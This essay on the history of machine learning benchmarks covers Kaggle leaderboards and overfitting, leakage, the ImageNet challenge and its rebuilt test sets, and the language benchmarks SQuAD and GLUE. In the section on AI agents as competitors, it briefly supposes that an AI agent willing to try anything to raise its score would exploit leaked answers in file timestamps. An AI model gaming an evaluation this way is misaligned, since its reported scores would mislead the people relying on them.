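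Kaggle kept the main features of Netflix's design. In its classic competitions, entrants download the test examples without the answers and upload their predictions. The site scores part of the test set, typically about 30%, for a public leaderboard. The private leaderboard uses the rest, stays hidden until the contest closes and determines the winners. Kaggle also limits how often a team may submit. As Sculley and others at Kaggle describe, some newer contests instead make entrants submit their programs, which Kaggle runs on hidden data without a network connection.

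Teams sometimes move up or down many places when the private leaderboard appears. Overfitting is one cause, but sampling error alone can produce shifts this large. If a contest has 10,000 test items, 3,000 of them public, a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points on the public items and 0.36 on the private ones. A hundred teams within half a point may therefore rank quite differently on the two leaderboards.

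### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

A public leaderboard can nevertheless mislead. Suppose it covers 10,000 yes/no questions, and an entrant submits 1,000 random answer sheets without looking at the data. Each sheet scores about 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The entrant then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. On average a sheet's score is 0.8 standard errors, or 0.4 points, from 50%, so the average score after the reversals is 50.4%.

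The entrant then answers each question by majority vote among the 1,000 sheets. For a given question, about 504 sheets on average have the right answer, and this number varies with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or about 15.8. The majority is right whenever the number is above 500, a threshold that lies a quarter of a standard deviation below the average. That happens about 60% of the time. With k sheets and n questions, the general result is approximately

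public score ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. A hundred sheets give about 53%, and a thousand give 60%.

The same entry scores 50% on the private questions, because the reversals carried information only about the public ones. By the usual formula, a score of 60% on 10,000 questions is 20 standard errors better than guessing. The formula fails here because it assumes that the test data are independent of the model, and the entrant built this model from the test scores.

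The usual precautions help only partly. Rounding the scores works only if it is coarser than the sampling error, and Kaggle traditionally rounds to five or six digits. A limit on submissions slows the attack. At Netflix's rate of one a day, 1,000 submissions would have taken almost the entire contest. But one team made 671 submissions to Kaggle's Heritage Health Prize, a two-year contest with $3 million in prizes. A later simulation of that contest used a version of the random method to raise an entry from 146th to sixth on the public leaderboard in about 700 submissions. The simulation relied on guesses at the hidden answers, so the exact ranks are only illustrative.

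### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals less about the test data. If a submission beats the team's previous best score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

This removes the information that the attack needs. The best of 1,000 random sheets would score only about 51.6%, so with a margin of 0.5 points the entrant would see the displayed score rise only a handful of times. A sheet that scored 49.6% and one that scored 50.4% would produce the same response, and the entrant could not tell which to reverse. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard stays accurate even if entrants base each submission on all the earlier feedback. They get around a known impossibility result by requiring the leaderboard to be accurate about each team's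 best submission, but not about every submission. They also tested the method on submission files from a Kaggle contest and found that it remained useful.

The guarantee costs a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable, but also calculates what happens when an entrant has several accounts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, keeping the error below ε requires a number of test examples on the order of

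M/ε³

where M is the number of accounts. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for ordinary sampling error, and an entrant with ten accounts makes the requirement ten times larger. Extra accounts are a realistic worry. At the end of 2007 the top two names on the Netflix leaderboard were BellKor and KorBell, and a blog post, *Netflix* (2007), guessed that the team was using a second name to get around the daily limit.

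Honest entrants would also lose information. In the last months of the Netflix Prize, teams followed changes of one basis point. A margin of ten basis points would have hidden most of those changes from them, but little that mattered to Netflix.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether entrants had overfit in practice, using more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Kaggle publishes the public and private scores of past submissions, so they could compare the two for each entry. If entrants had been fitting accidents of the public items, public scores would be consistently better than private ones, and entries that led on the public leaderboard would drop on the private one. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Sculley and others at Kaggle describe being "deeply surprised"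 by this line of work, which also includes a similar finding about the heavily reused test set of ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary entrants fit their models to a large training set rather than trying to learn the hidden answers, and most changes to such a model affect the public and private items in the same way. Entrants also know that the private score decides the prize, so they gain nothing from an improvement that appears only on the public leaderboard. The second reason does not apply to a benchmark with a single test set, where a researcher can publish the inflated score. The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence about contests that hold back a second test set, but weaker evidence about leaderboards in general.

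### Data leakage

Data leakage has done more visible damage. It occurs when the data contain a clue to the answer that would not be available in real use. A private leaderboard does not detect it, because the private items usually contain the clue too, so a model that exploits it scores well on both the public and private leaderboards.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that each competition has "more ways to go wrong than to go right", and give examples from more than a decade of Kaggle contests. In a contest on finding extraterrestrial signals in radio recordings, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps unchanged, so entrants could work out the labels from the files' dates. The artificial signals in the same contest were also generated by code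 that stored numbers less precisely than the background recordings did, and entrants could identify them by the tiny difference. In a contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that had already described the test data. Some medical images have contained a hand-drawn circle around the suspicious patch of skin.

Some entrants cheat deliberately. In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team that won a $10,000 contest on predicting pet adoptions. The team had collected the test answers from the pet adoption website and disguised their use, according to Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*.

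### Competitions as the standard of rigour

Sculley and colleagues, who work at Kaggle, argue from this experience that overfitting has proved a minor problem and that leakage is now the main threat, because companies train language models on so much of the internet that the test questions may be in the training data. Every major language model the team tried contained detailed information about standard Kaggle test datasets. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. Every published benchmark would then count as leaked, so researchers would have to give up some reproducibility and rely on a steady supply of new tests.

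Some researchers argue that competitions make good tests because all the entrants face a new problem at the same time. The safest contests use answers that nobody knows while entrants are building their models. In one, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize, a contest in repairing software, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on problems that programmers have reported in the meantime.

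The Netflix Prize supports the narrower part of the argument. With a hidden test set and a limit on submissions, thousands of teams competed for almost three years with barely any overfitting, and the winning score was a trustworthy measure of rating error. The contest could not show whether rating error was worth measuring. Sculley and colleagues say that hosts have strong incentives to choose good metrics. They mention a contest on mRNA vaccine stability in which entrants improved the best predictions by 25% in four weeks, and the results held for longer molecules than those in the contest. Netflix had the same incentives, but its metric went out of date within about a year. Sculley and colleagues also recommend studying how well competition results carry over to real problems, which suggests that nobody has yet measured this across many contests.

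Sculley and colleagues are also less persuasive on deadlines. They answer the objection that a deadline shuts out valuable late work by noting that combining the submissions to a finished contest has hardly ever improved on the top entries, so entrants must have already found nearly all the possible gains. In the Netflix Prize, two leading teams were stuck at an error of about 0.8596 in the spring of 2009, and a merged team that included both had reached 0.8558 by June. Some of that gain came from new ideas, but blending across teams clearly helped too. Combining submissions after a contest may add little now because Kaggle teams have learned to blend everything before the deadline. Sculley and colleagues also have an interest in the conclusion as Kaggle employees, though their evidence on leaks is mostly a list of their own site's failures.

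### AI agents as competitors

AI systems can now do much of what a Kaggle entrant does. In 2024 Chan and colleagues at OpenAI released MLE-bench, which gives an AI agent the data and instructions from 75 past Kaggle competitions. The agent must write and run its own code, train models and produce predictions, and the benchmark compares its score with the historical leaderboard. The best agent at the time earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. In a large contest, that means finishing in about the top tenth of teams. In January 2026 the developers of an agent called ML-Master 2.0 reported a medal rate of 56.4%, and much stronger models have come out since.

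By the standard Sculley and colleagues propose, all 75 of these contests had leaked before the benchmark existed. Winners often post their methods on Kaggle's forums, and a model may have read them, so its medal in an old contest can reflect memory as well as skill. A live contest avoids this, but a company with enough computing power can have agents try thousands of variations and blend the best. The Ensemble worked the same way in its last week, using 30 people in several time zones instead of agents. The ranking then depends partly on how much computing each entrant can afford, which makes a high Kaggle rank, used by some people as a credential, harder to interpret.

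The host still has to decide what to predict, choose the metric and find data leaks before the entrants do. Mistakes in that work do more harm when the entrants are stronger. For example, an AI agent that will try anything to raise its score is more likely than a human team to notice that the dates on the files give away the answers.

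## The ImageNet challenge

From 2010 to 2017, a group of university computer scientists ran the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs had to name the object in a photograph. It drew far fewer teams than the Netflix Prize, with 11 in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. Most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks because of the 2012 results.

### A million labelled photographs

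The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues first described in 2009. They took nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to confirm that each picture matched its noun. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, reports that ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

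Many researchers saw little point in a collection as large as ImageNet. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) quotes Deng recalling the objection: "If you can't even do one object well, why would you do thousands". PASCAL VOC, the leading contest of the time, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. Deng and Li were proposing what the field should attempt next, before any benchmark rewarded that work.

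The contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, with about 1.2 million training images and, from 2011, 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. They drew the first set of categories at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120.

Labelling every object in every picture would have cost too much, so each image had a single label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not know which to name. The organisers therefore let it give five answers per image and counted an error only if all five were wrong:

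error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

The ImageNet challenge measured entries by their top-5 error, the fraction of test images for which none of a program's five answers matched the label. The organisers also tried counting only the first answer, and a measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures put the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

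The top-5 rule can score single images oddly. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog sitting on a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". A program that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full credit. One that answers "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" gets none, although all five answers are plausible.

### AlexNet

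Until 2012 the leading teams designed a way to describe each patch of a photograph, for example by the directions of its edges, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on the descriptions. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, later known as AlexNet. This type of network slides small filters over the image to detect patterns, and further layers combine small patterns into larger ones. It learns the filters from the labelled photographs, so nobody has to design the descriptions.

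AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. A version also trained on extra ImageNet pictures reached 15.3%. With 100,000 test images, the 9.8-point gap is more than 50 times its standard error, so luck cannot explain it. The older methods had also stopped improving. The 2011 winner's error was 25.8%, and none of AlexNet's five rivals in 2012 beat that, although the dog breeds added that year had probably made the task harder.

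| Year | Winner | Type of method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | hand-designed descriptions | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | hand-designed descriptions | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | neural network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | neural network | 2.25% |

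Koch and Peterson call AlexNet's design nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. LeNet had about 10,000 parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training, while AlexNet had 60 million. Krizhevsky's team could train a network that large because they used graphics cards, which were made for video games. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have written that most computer vision researchers had largely abandoned this type of network before the 2012 contest.

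The ImageNet contest could persuade sceptics where papers had failed, because the leading experts on the older methods had tuned those methods to win and the organisers held the answers for the test images. In a paper, researchers usually run the competing methods themselves and have little reason to get the best out of them, so a sceptic can attribute the result to a badly tuned competitor or a convenient dataset.

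A shared score did not by itself draw wide attention to a method. Dotan and Milli note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland had won four computer vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012, the last ten days before the ImageNet result. Few people outside the specialty noticed. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet had more influence because it was much larger, which led researchers to hope that success there would carry over to other problems. Sutskever said it was clear that anyone who did really well on ImageNet "could solve image recognition". In 2012 nobody had tested whether ImageNet scores measured that broader ability, which is a question of construct validity.

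Researchers quickly switched to convolutional networks. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the first three years combined, and the vast majority used them. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. Oxford's VGG group entered a system based on hand-designed image descriptions in 2012 and had an error of 27.0%. Two years later it entered a neural network and had an error of 7.3%, just behind the winner. Google hired Hinton and Facebook hired LeCun to work in their new AI laboratories. Escalante and Kruchinina call the contest a catalyst and a solid test bed for these methods, but not their cause, which seems fair because the basic design was more than 20 years old.

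### Did the rivals fade because they were worse?

Koch and Peterson tried to measure what happened to the other methods. They searched the titles, abstracts and topics of 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI conferences, for keywords linked to five approaches. They then estimated the publication rate for each approach. The rate for neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, while the rates for rivals such as support vector machines and Bayesian models stayed about the same. Koch and Peterson count this as a decline for the rivals, because AI publishing as a whole was growing exponentially and their share of it was shrinking. They present these trends as evidence that the field became a monoculture.

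Koch and Peterson give several causes besides the incentive to make small improvements to the leading method. One is that machine learning papers have largely replaced learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which methods learn well from little data, with tables of final accuracy. Another is money. Larger networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, and technology companies could afford both. Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, against at least $20 billion from Google, Microsoft and Meta. An Apple scientist told them that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance" because the gain was guaranteed, unlike an intellectual breakthrough.

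The simpler explanation for the shift to deep learning is that the rival methods were worse. AlexNet won by almost ten percentage points, and the winning error rate fell by more than half in the next two years. Groups such as VGG, which had spent years on the older methods, gave them up. Koch and Peterson themselves write that the other families of methods could not exploit graphics cards or large datasets to the same extent. It is sensible to leave a method that has lost badly, and a count of papers would look the same whether researchers left for that reason or because reviewers rewarded only top scores.

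The rival methods were not worse for every problem, though. Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists still use them where training a large network is impractical. The ImageNet result justified switching to large networks for large collections of photographs. It was weaker evidence for problems with a few thousand examples, or problems where people need to know how the program reached its answer. Since the field was publishing several times as many papers, it might have been expected to publish more on those problems too.

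Some researchers also wanted more theory. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an awards speech at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to compare deep learning to alchemy, because so much of the training relied on trial and error that nobody could explain. LeCun replied that keeping to methods you can analyse while ignoring methods that work better is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. This is a fair defence of choosing methods by score, but it assumes that a higher score means a better method.

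### The values in the score

Dotan and Milli argue that the ImageNet results show deep learning to be better only to people who have already accepted certain conditions. One method may do better with little data and another with plenty, so their ranking depends on how much data the judges supply. The same is true of computing power. ImageNet supplied more labelled images than any earlier contest and did not penalise heavy computing. Deep learning does best under these conditions, and Dotan and Milli conclude that the contest favoured it. They also cite an OpenAI analysis, which found that the computing power used in landmark AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards.

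Dotan and Milli ask who gains and who loses when a field judges methods this way. Methods that need thousands of graphics cards favour rich companies and make everyone else depend on them. They compare this dependence with the case of golden rice, a genetically modified crop meant to cure vitamin A deficiency, which critics say would make poor farmers rely on Western suppliers even if the seed were cheap. Large training runs also use a lot of energy, and large datasets often include personal information. Judging methods by accuracy raises a similar problem, because a lender might predict defaults more accurately by using applicants' race, which American law forbids.

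Their argument is stronger for the years after 2012, when researchers went on ranking methods by accuracy alone after the costs had become large. It does not show that the 2012 comparison was unfair. The organisers had fixed the size of the dataset before any team entered a neural network, the losing teams had accepted the scoring rule in advance, and nobody forced VGG to change its method. The ImageNet contest did not include training cost in its rankings, but a leaderboard could report it beside accuracy, so that researchers who care about energy use or access could see how much each extra point of accuracy added to it.

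### Baidu's 200 submissions

By 2015 the leading companies were competing for tenths of a percentage point. In May the Chinese search company Baidu announced a top-5 error of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.94%. All three were below 5%, roughly a trained person's error rate on the same task, so the contest became a matter of public prestige.

The organisers ran a server that scored entries against the hidden labels and allowed each team two submissions a week. At the start of June 2015 they announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November and mid-May, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team had made more than 40 of those submissions in five days in March. The organisers asked the team not to submit anything for 12 months. Baidu apologised, withdrew the result and later dismissed Ren Wu, the scientist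 who had led the team.

Baidu's extra submissions may have helped it less than one would expect from the scandal. At an error of 4.6%, the standard error on 100,000 images is about 0.07 points. If a team submitted 48 equally good and unrelated entries and reported the best, luck would lower its reported error by about 0.15 points on average. With 200 entries, luck would lower it by about 0.18. The additional 150 attempts would therefore have gained Baidu three or four hundredths of a point by luck alone, while it led Google by 0.24. A team that used the scores to choose and blend its models could have gained more, as the random-answer attack on Kaggle's leaderboards shows.

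The organisers had good reason to punish the use of fake accounts to get around the submission limit. Other teams had kept to the limit, and a ranking means little if some entrants can get extra attempts. But the limit applied only to the 100,000 test images scored on the server. ImageNet also has a validation set of 50,000 images with published labels, intended for tuning, and most papers both tuned their models and reported their results on it. Researchers could check their scores on this set as often as they liked, and had done so for years.

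### Rebuilding the test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much damage this had done. They built a new set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, taking Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals and giving Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions. They then used both sets to score models from a decade of research, counting only each model's first answer, which is stricter than the contest's top-5 rule.

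"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing models on new images collected by following the original dataset's procedure. Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the contest winners in 2013 and 2014, so the drop was equivalent to roughly five years of progress.

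Recht and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy into three parts. Sampling error could explain some of it, but with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval is at most one percentage point either way. Overfitting to the old images could explain another part. The rest would come from some systematic difference between the two sets of photographs.

Overfitting should have hit the newest models hardest, because researchers had developed them after years of feedback from the same images. Instead the newer models lost slightly less. A straight line fits the results well:

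new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 60% accuracy on the old images would have about 46.4% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would have 68.6%, so a 20-point lead grows to about 22 points. Researchers' gains on the old test therefore carried over to new photographs. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount.

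"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" presents stronger evidence for a difference between the original and new photographs. For each image, the researchers recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object, and they built three test sets with different average shares.

| Test set | Average share of workers who chose the image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
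| Closest match to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Images chosen by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Images chosen most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet the average score varies by 14 points between them, as much as accuracy varies among nearly all the networks developed after AlexNet. A claim that a program names objects 80% of the time, or better than a person, therefore depends heavily on how the pictures were filtered. Recht and colleagues did not test people on the new ImageNet images, but they did test them on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, and the new pictures made little difference to human accuracy.

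### Why the order survives

The models ranked almost the same on the rebuilt test as on the original. Most kept their place or moved by one or two, and AlexNet was 64th on both lists. At the top, the fourth-best model on the old images came first on the new ones and the old leader came third, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. The rebuilt test confirmed the large differences between models but did not settle the close ones.

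Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order holds. Give each image a difficulty τ and each program a skill s, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution function from the leaderboard attack. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

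If two programs have skills of 1 and 1.5, and μ is 0 and σ is 1, their accuracies are 76% and 86%. If the new pictures are harder, so that μ is 0.5, the accuracies of the same programs fall to 64% and 76%. The better program still leads and loses less accuracy. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The model assumes that every image tests the same single skill, which is why it gives this result.

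For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset with the same number of categories as ImageNet and about as many images, but made it otherwise as different as possible. It used noisy images from a web crawl instead of images that people had checked. They then trained six network designs from scratch on this dataset, each of which had raised the score on ImageNet. The six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Six designs can be ordered in 720 ways, so a match by chance is very unlikely. The improvement from each design to the next was also similar on the two datasets.

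Hardt concludes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but model rankings usually do. The book calls these rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Freiesleben and Zezulka reach nearly the same conclusion, and add that models trained on ImageNet lose accuracy sharply on blurred or slightly altered images.

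Image recognisers' rankings on the benchmark carry over to new pictures, which answers much of the worry about reused test sets, but their absolute scores do not. An engineer can therefore reasonably choose the higher-ranked of two recognisers, but its score is a poor guide to how often it will be wrong on the pictures it will be used on. That error rate matters most when deciding whether a recogniser is safe enough to steer a car or read a scan.

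All six designs in ImageNot were neural networks. The experiment shows that ImageNet ranked these networks well, but it provides little evidence about whether the support vector machines and other methods that researchers abandoned after 2012 would have lost on different kinds of problem.

### Whether naming objects was the right task

Other experiments have found cases where the ranking does not hold. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) tested 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks on ImageNet and other image datasets. Networks that did well on ImageNet also did well on the Insects dataset, but they tended to do badly on Powerline, which in the simple model above means that Powerline tested a different skill.

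The reason may be that the number of categories affects which design is best. In the same experiment, the researchers also trained the networks on versions of ImageNet with fewer categories. When they used those results together with the original ones, the average correlation with other datasets became two and a half times as strong. ImageNot could not have revealed this effect because it had as many categories as ImageNet.

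Gains on ImageNet did not always carry over to practical tasks. An earlier study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues found that 16 networks ranked in almost the same order on other standard benchmarks as on ImageNet. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined data collected for practical purposes and found that, in some cases, a one-point gain on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of less than 0.05 points on the task. Getting more training data, or altering existing images to make them more varied, often helped more than using a newer network.

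Shirali and Hardt's *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* supports a long-standing suspicion that ImageNet's pictures are stereotyped and too simple. The paper compared them with images found by searching captions alone, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on those images. ImageNet's makers had shown each picture to workers and asked whether it contained the object, which favours typical, uncluttered views. Recognising objects through a camera in a kitchen or on a road is harder than the contest's task.

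A ranking compares answers to a question that someone else has chosen, so it cannot show whether the question is a good one. ImageNet was a good choice in 2009. It was much more ambitious than earlier benchmarks, and work on it produced techniques that researchers now use well beyond photographs. It was a weaker choice once the winning error had fallen to 2.25% and the organisers had stopped the contest, but papers went on reporting ImageNet scores for years.

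By then the original labels limited how well ImageNet could measure progress. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes new human judgments of the validation images that allow several correct labels for one picture. Accuracy on the old labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well for the weaker half of the models tested, but less well for the stronger half. Several of the best models agreed with the new judgments more often than the original labels did. Raising such a model's score on the original labels any further might only have taught it to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

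## Score tables as a condition of publication: the language benchmarks

ImageNet's organisers held a contest once a year and named a winner. From 2016, many researchers working on language instead used website leaderboards that accepted new entries for years. The reward for a top score was a published paper, and the usual way to get published became to include a table with the new model's result in bold.

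### SQuAD

Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, in 2016. Crowd workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a program had to answer each one by finding the right stretch of words in the paragraph. Stanford kept the test set private and ran the submitted programs on it.

It scored them in two ways. Exact match counted only answers identical to one that a person had marked. F1 gave partial credit by combining precision P and recall R, the measures used in document search, applied here to the words of the answer:

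F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose the right answer is "Denver Broncos" and the program marks "Denver Broncos team". Two of the three marked words are right and no word of the answer is missing, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The exact match score is zero because the marked text has an extra word.

In January 2018 programs from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human exact-match score of 82.3%, though both still trailed people on F1. The human score understated how well people understood the paragraphs, because it measured how often one crowd worker marked exactly the same words as others had, and a worker who included an extra word was counted as wrong. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added a sentence to each paragraph, one that resembled the question without answering it, and the average F1 of 16 published programs fell from 75% to 36%.

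The Stanford group responded with SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that looked answerable but were not. Models passed the human score on it within about a year, according to the blog survey *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*. Models had taken more than 15 years to do so on older benchmarks such as MNIST.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A program built for SQuAD could not do other language tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward models that could use the same knowledge of English in many tasks. It combines nine existing datasets. In one, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical; in another, whether a film review is positive; and in several, whether one sentence follows from another. Some datasets have hundreds of thousands of training examples, but one has only 634. Wang and colleagues expected a model trained from scratch on each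 task to do badly on the small datasets, so a team would need a model that had already learned about language from other data.

The GLUE benchmark set goals for the field just as researchers had begun to pretrain neural networks on large amounts of unlabelled text before adapting them to particular tasks. It let them show what pretraining could do. Its leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their scores on nine tasks.

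| Model | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best model without pretraining beyond single words | 63.7 |
| Model based on ELMo, an early pretraining method | 66.5 |
| GPT, from OpenAI | 72.8 |
| BERT, from Google | 80.2 |
| Human baseline | 87.1 |
| Best model in July 2019 | 88.4 |

Models therefore passed the human baseline little more than a year after GLUE appeared. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019), which introduced GLUE's successor, reports these figures and explains why the human comparison deserves caution. One GLUE task, WNLI, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The correct answer to 65% of its 146 test questions is "no", and many teams submitted "no" for all of them. In 2019 several teams found a way to generate extra training examples for the task, and accuracy reached 90.4%. That gain of about 25 points added 2.8 points to the nine-task average, about twice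 the margin by which the best model beat people.

GLUE also came with 1,100 diagnostic examples that language experts wrote to test particular difficulties. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 1, the leading models scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80. These people were language researchers, so they set a higher standard than the non-experts who scored 87.1. The gap is still large, but the diagnostic score did not affect a model's rank.

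SuperGLUE, released in May 2019, kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six. Its makers asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. They rejected some over licences or awkward formats, and dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for a model based on BERT. They expected significant progress to require "substantive innovations" in several areas. That October Google's T5, a much larger model built on the same general approach as BERT, scored 88.9 against a human baseline of 89.8. In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3.

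### How far reviewers require a best score

In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024) counted by hand the experimental results in the tables of the 50 most cited computational linguistics papers of each year from 2014 to 2023, leaving out dataset descriptions and margins of error. The count rose steeply, and by the end of that period about three-quarters of the papers had 100 to 300 results and the rest had up to 1,000. The essay is openly an opinion piece, and longer tables might only mean that authors were testing more carefully.

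The evidence that GLUE became compulsory is more direct. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one reported results on GLUE. They also write that reviewers will eventually tell any machine learning researcher that a method was not tested on a certain dataset, or that its score there is not the state of the art. All eight authors worked at Google or DeepMind and published often, so they knew reviewing well, but they did not count how often reviewers made these comments.

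ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, has no written rule that a paper must report a state-of-the-art result. Its guide for reviewers says that the lack of one is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. The organisers probably included this because some reviewers were rejecting papers for that reason. Interviewees in *The Trust Paradox* described a demand for comparison with the best models, which is also weaker than a demand to beat them. A best score was probably never strictly necessary, but it was the safest way to satisfy a sceptical reviewer.

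Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis point out that if every published method must beat its rivals, readers learn little from a claim that one has. Chance makes such claims even less informative, because a change that has no effect on a model's true accuracy will still raise its measured score about half the time, and authors are more likely to submit the changes that raised it.

### Papers with Code

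Before 2018, researchers often had to search the literature to find the best score on a benchmark. Papers with Code, a website launched that year and later run by Facebook's AI research division, linked papers to their code and collected their results into a leaderboard for each task. Software extracted many of the scores from tables in the papers. Reviewers could then quickly check a paper's claim to the best score against the leaderboard.

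The site was also a source of datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) lists it among six widely used ones and reproduces its page for Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures. The page carried a warning that the makers had withdrawn the data because of offensive content.

Meta, formerly Facebook, closed Papers with Code in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) counts 9,327 lost leaderboards, though Codesota presents itself as the site's successor and has reason to stress the loss. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of the information, including old result tables and links to independent researchers' code, cannot be fully recovered. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered a replacement. It accepted only models publicly available on Hugging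 Face's own site, whereas Papers with Code had listed results from anywhere.

In May 2026 an engineer at Hugging Face relaunched the old site under a similar address. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, described a site with about 3,000 results, and with leaderboards that use more than one metric. The speech recognition table, for instance, gives a model's speed as well as its word error rate. For several years much of the field had relied on one company's free service to track who led, and had no backup when the company lost interest.

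### Few datasets, from few institutions

While the site was running, researchers could use its records to measure the field's habits. For a 2021 study, Bernard Koch, who later wrote the history of AI's "monoculture" with Peterson, worked with Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster to examine the records of about 130 task communities (groups of researchers working on the same task) and the tens of thousands of papers they had produced. Koch explained the results in *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (AIhub, 2022).

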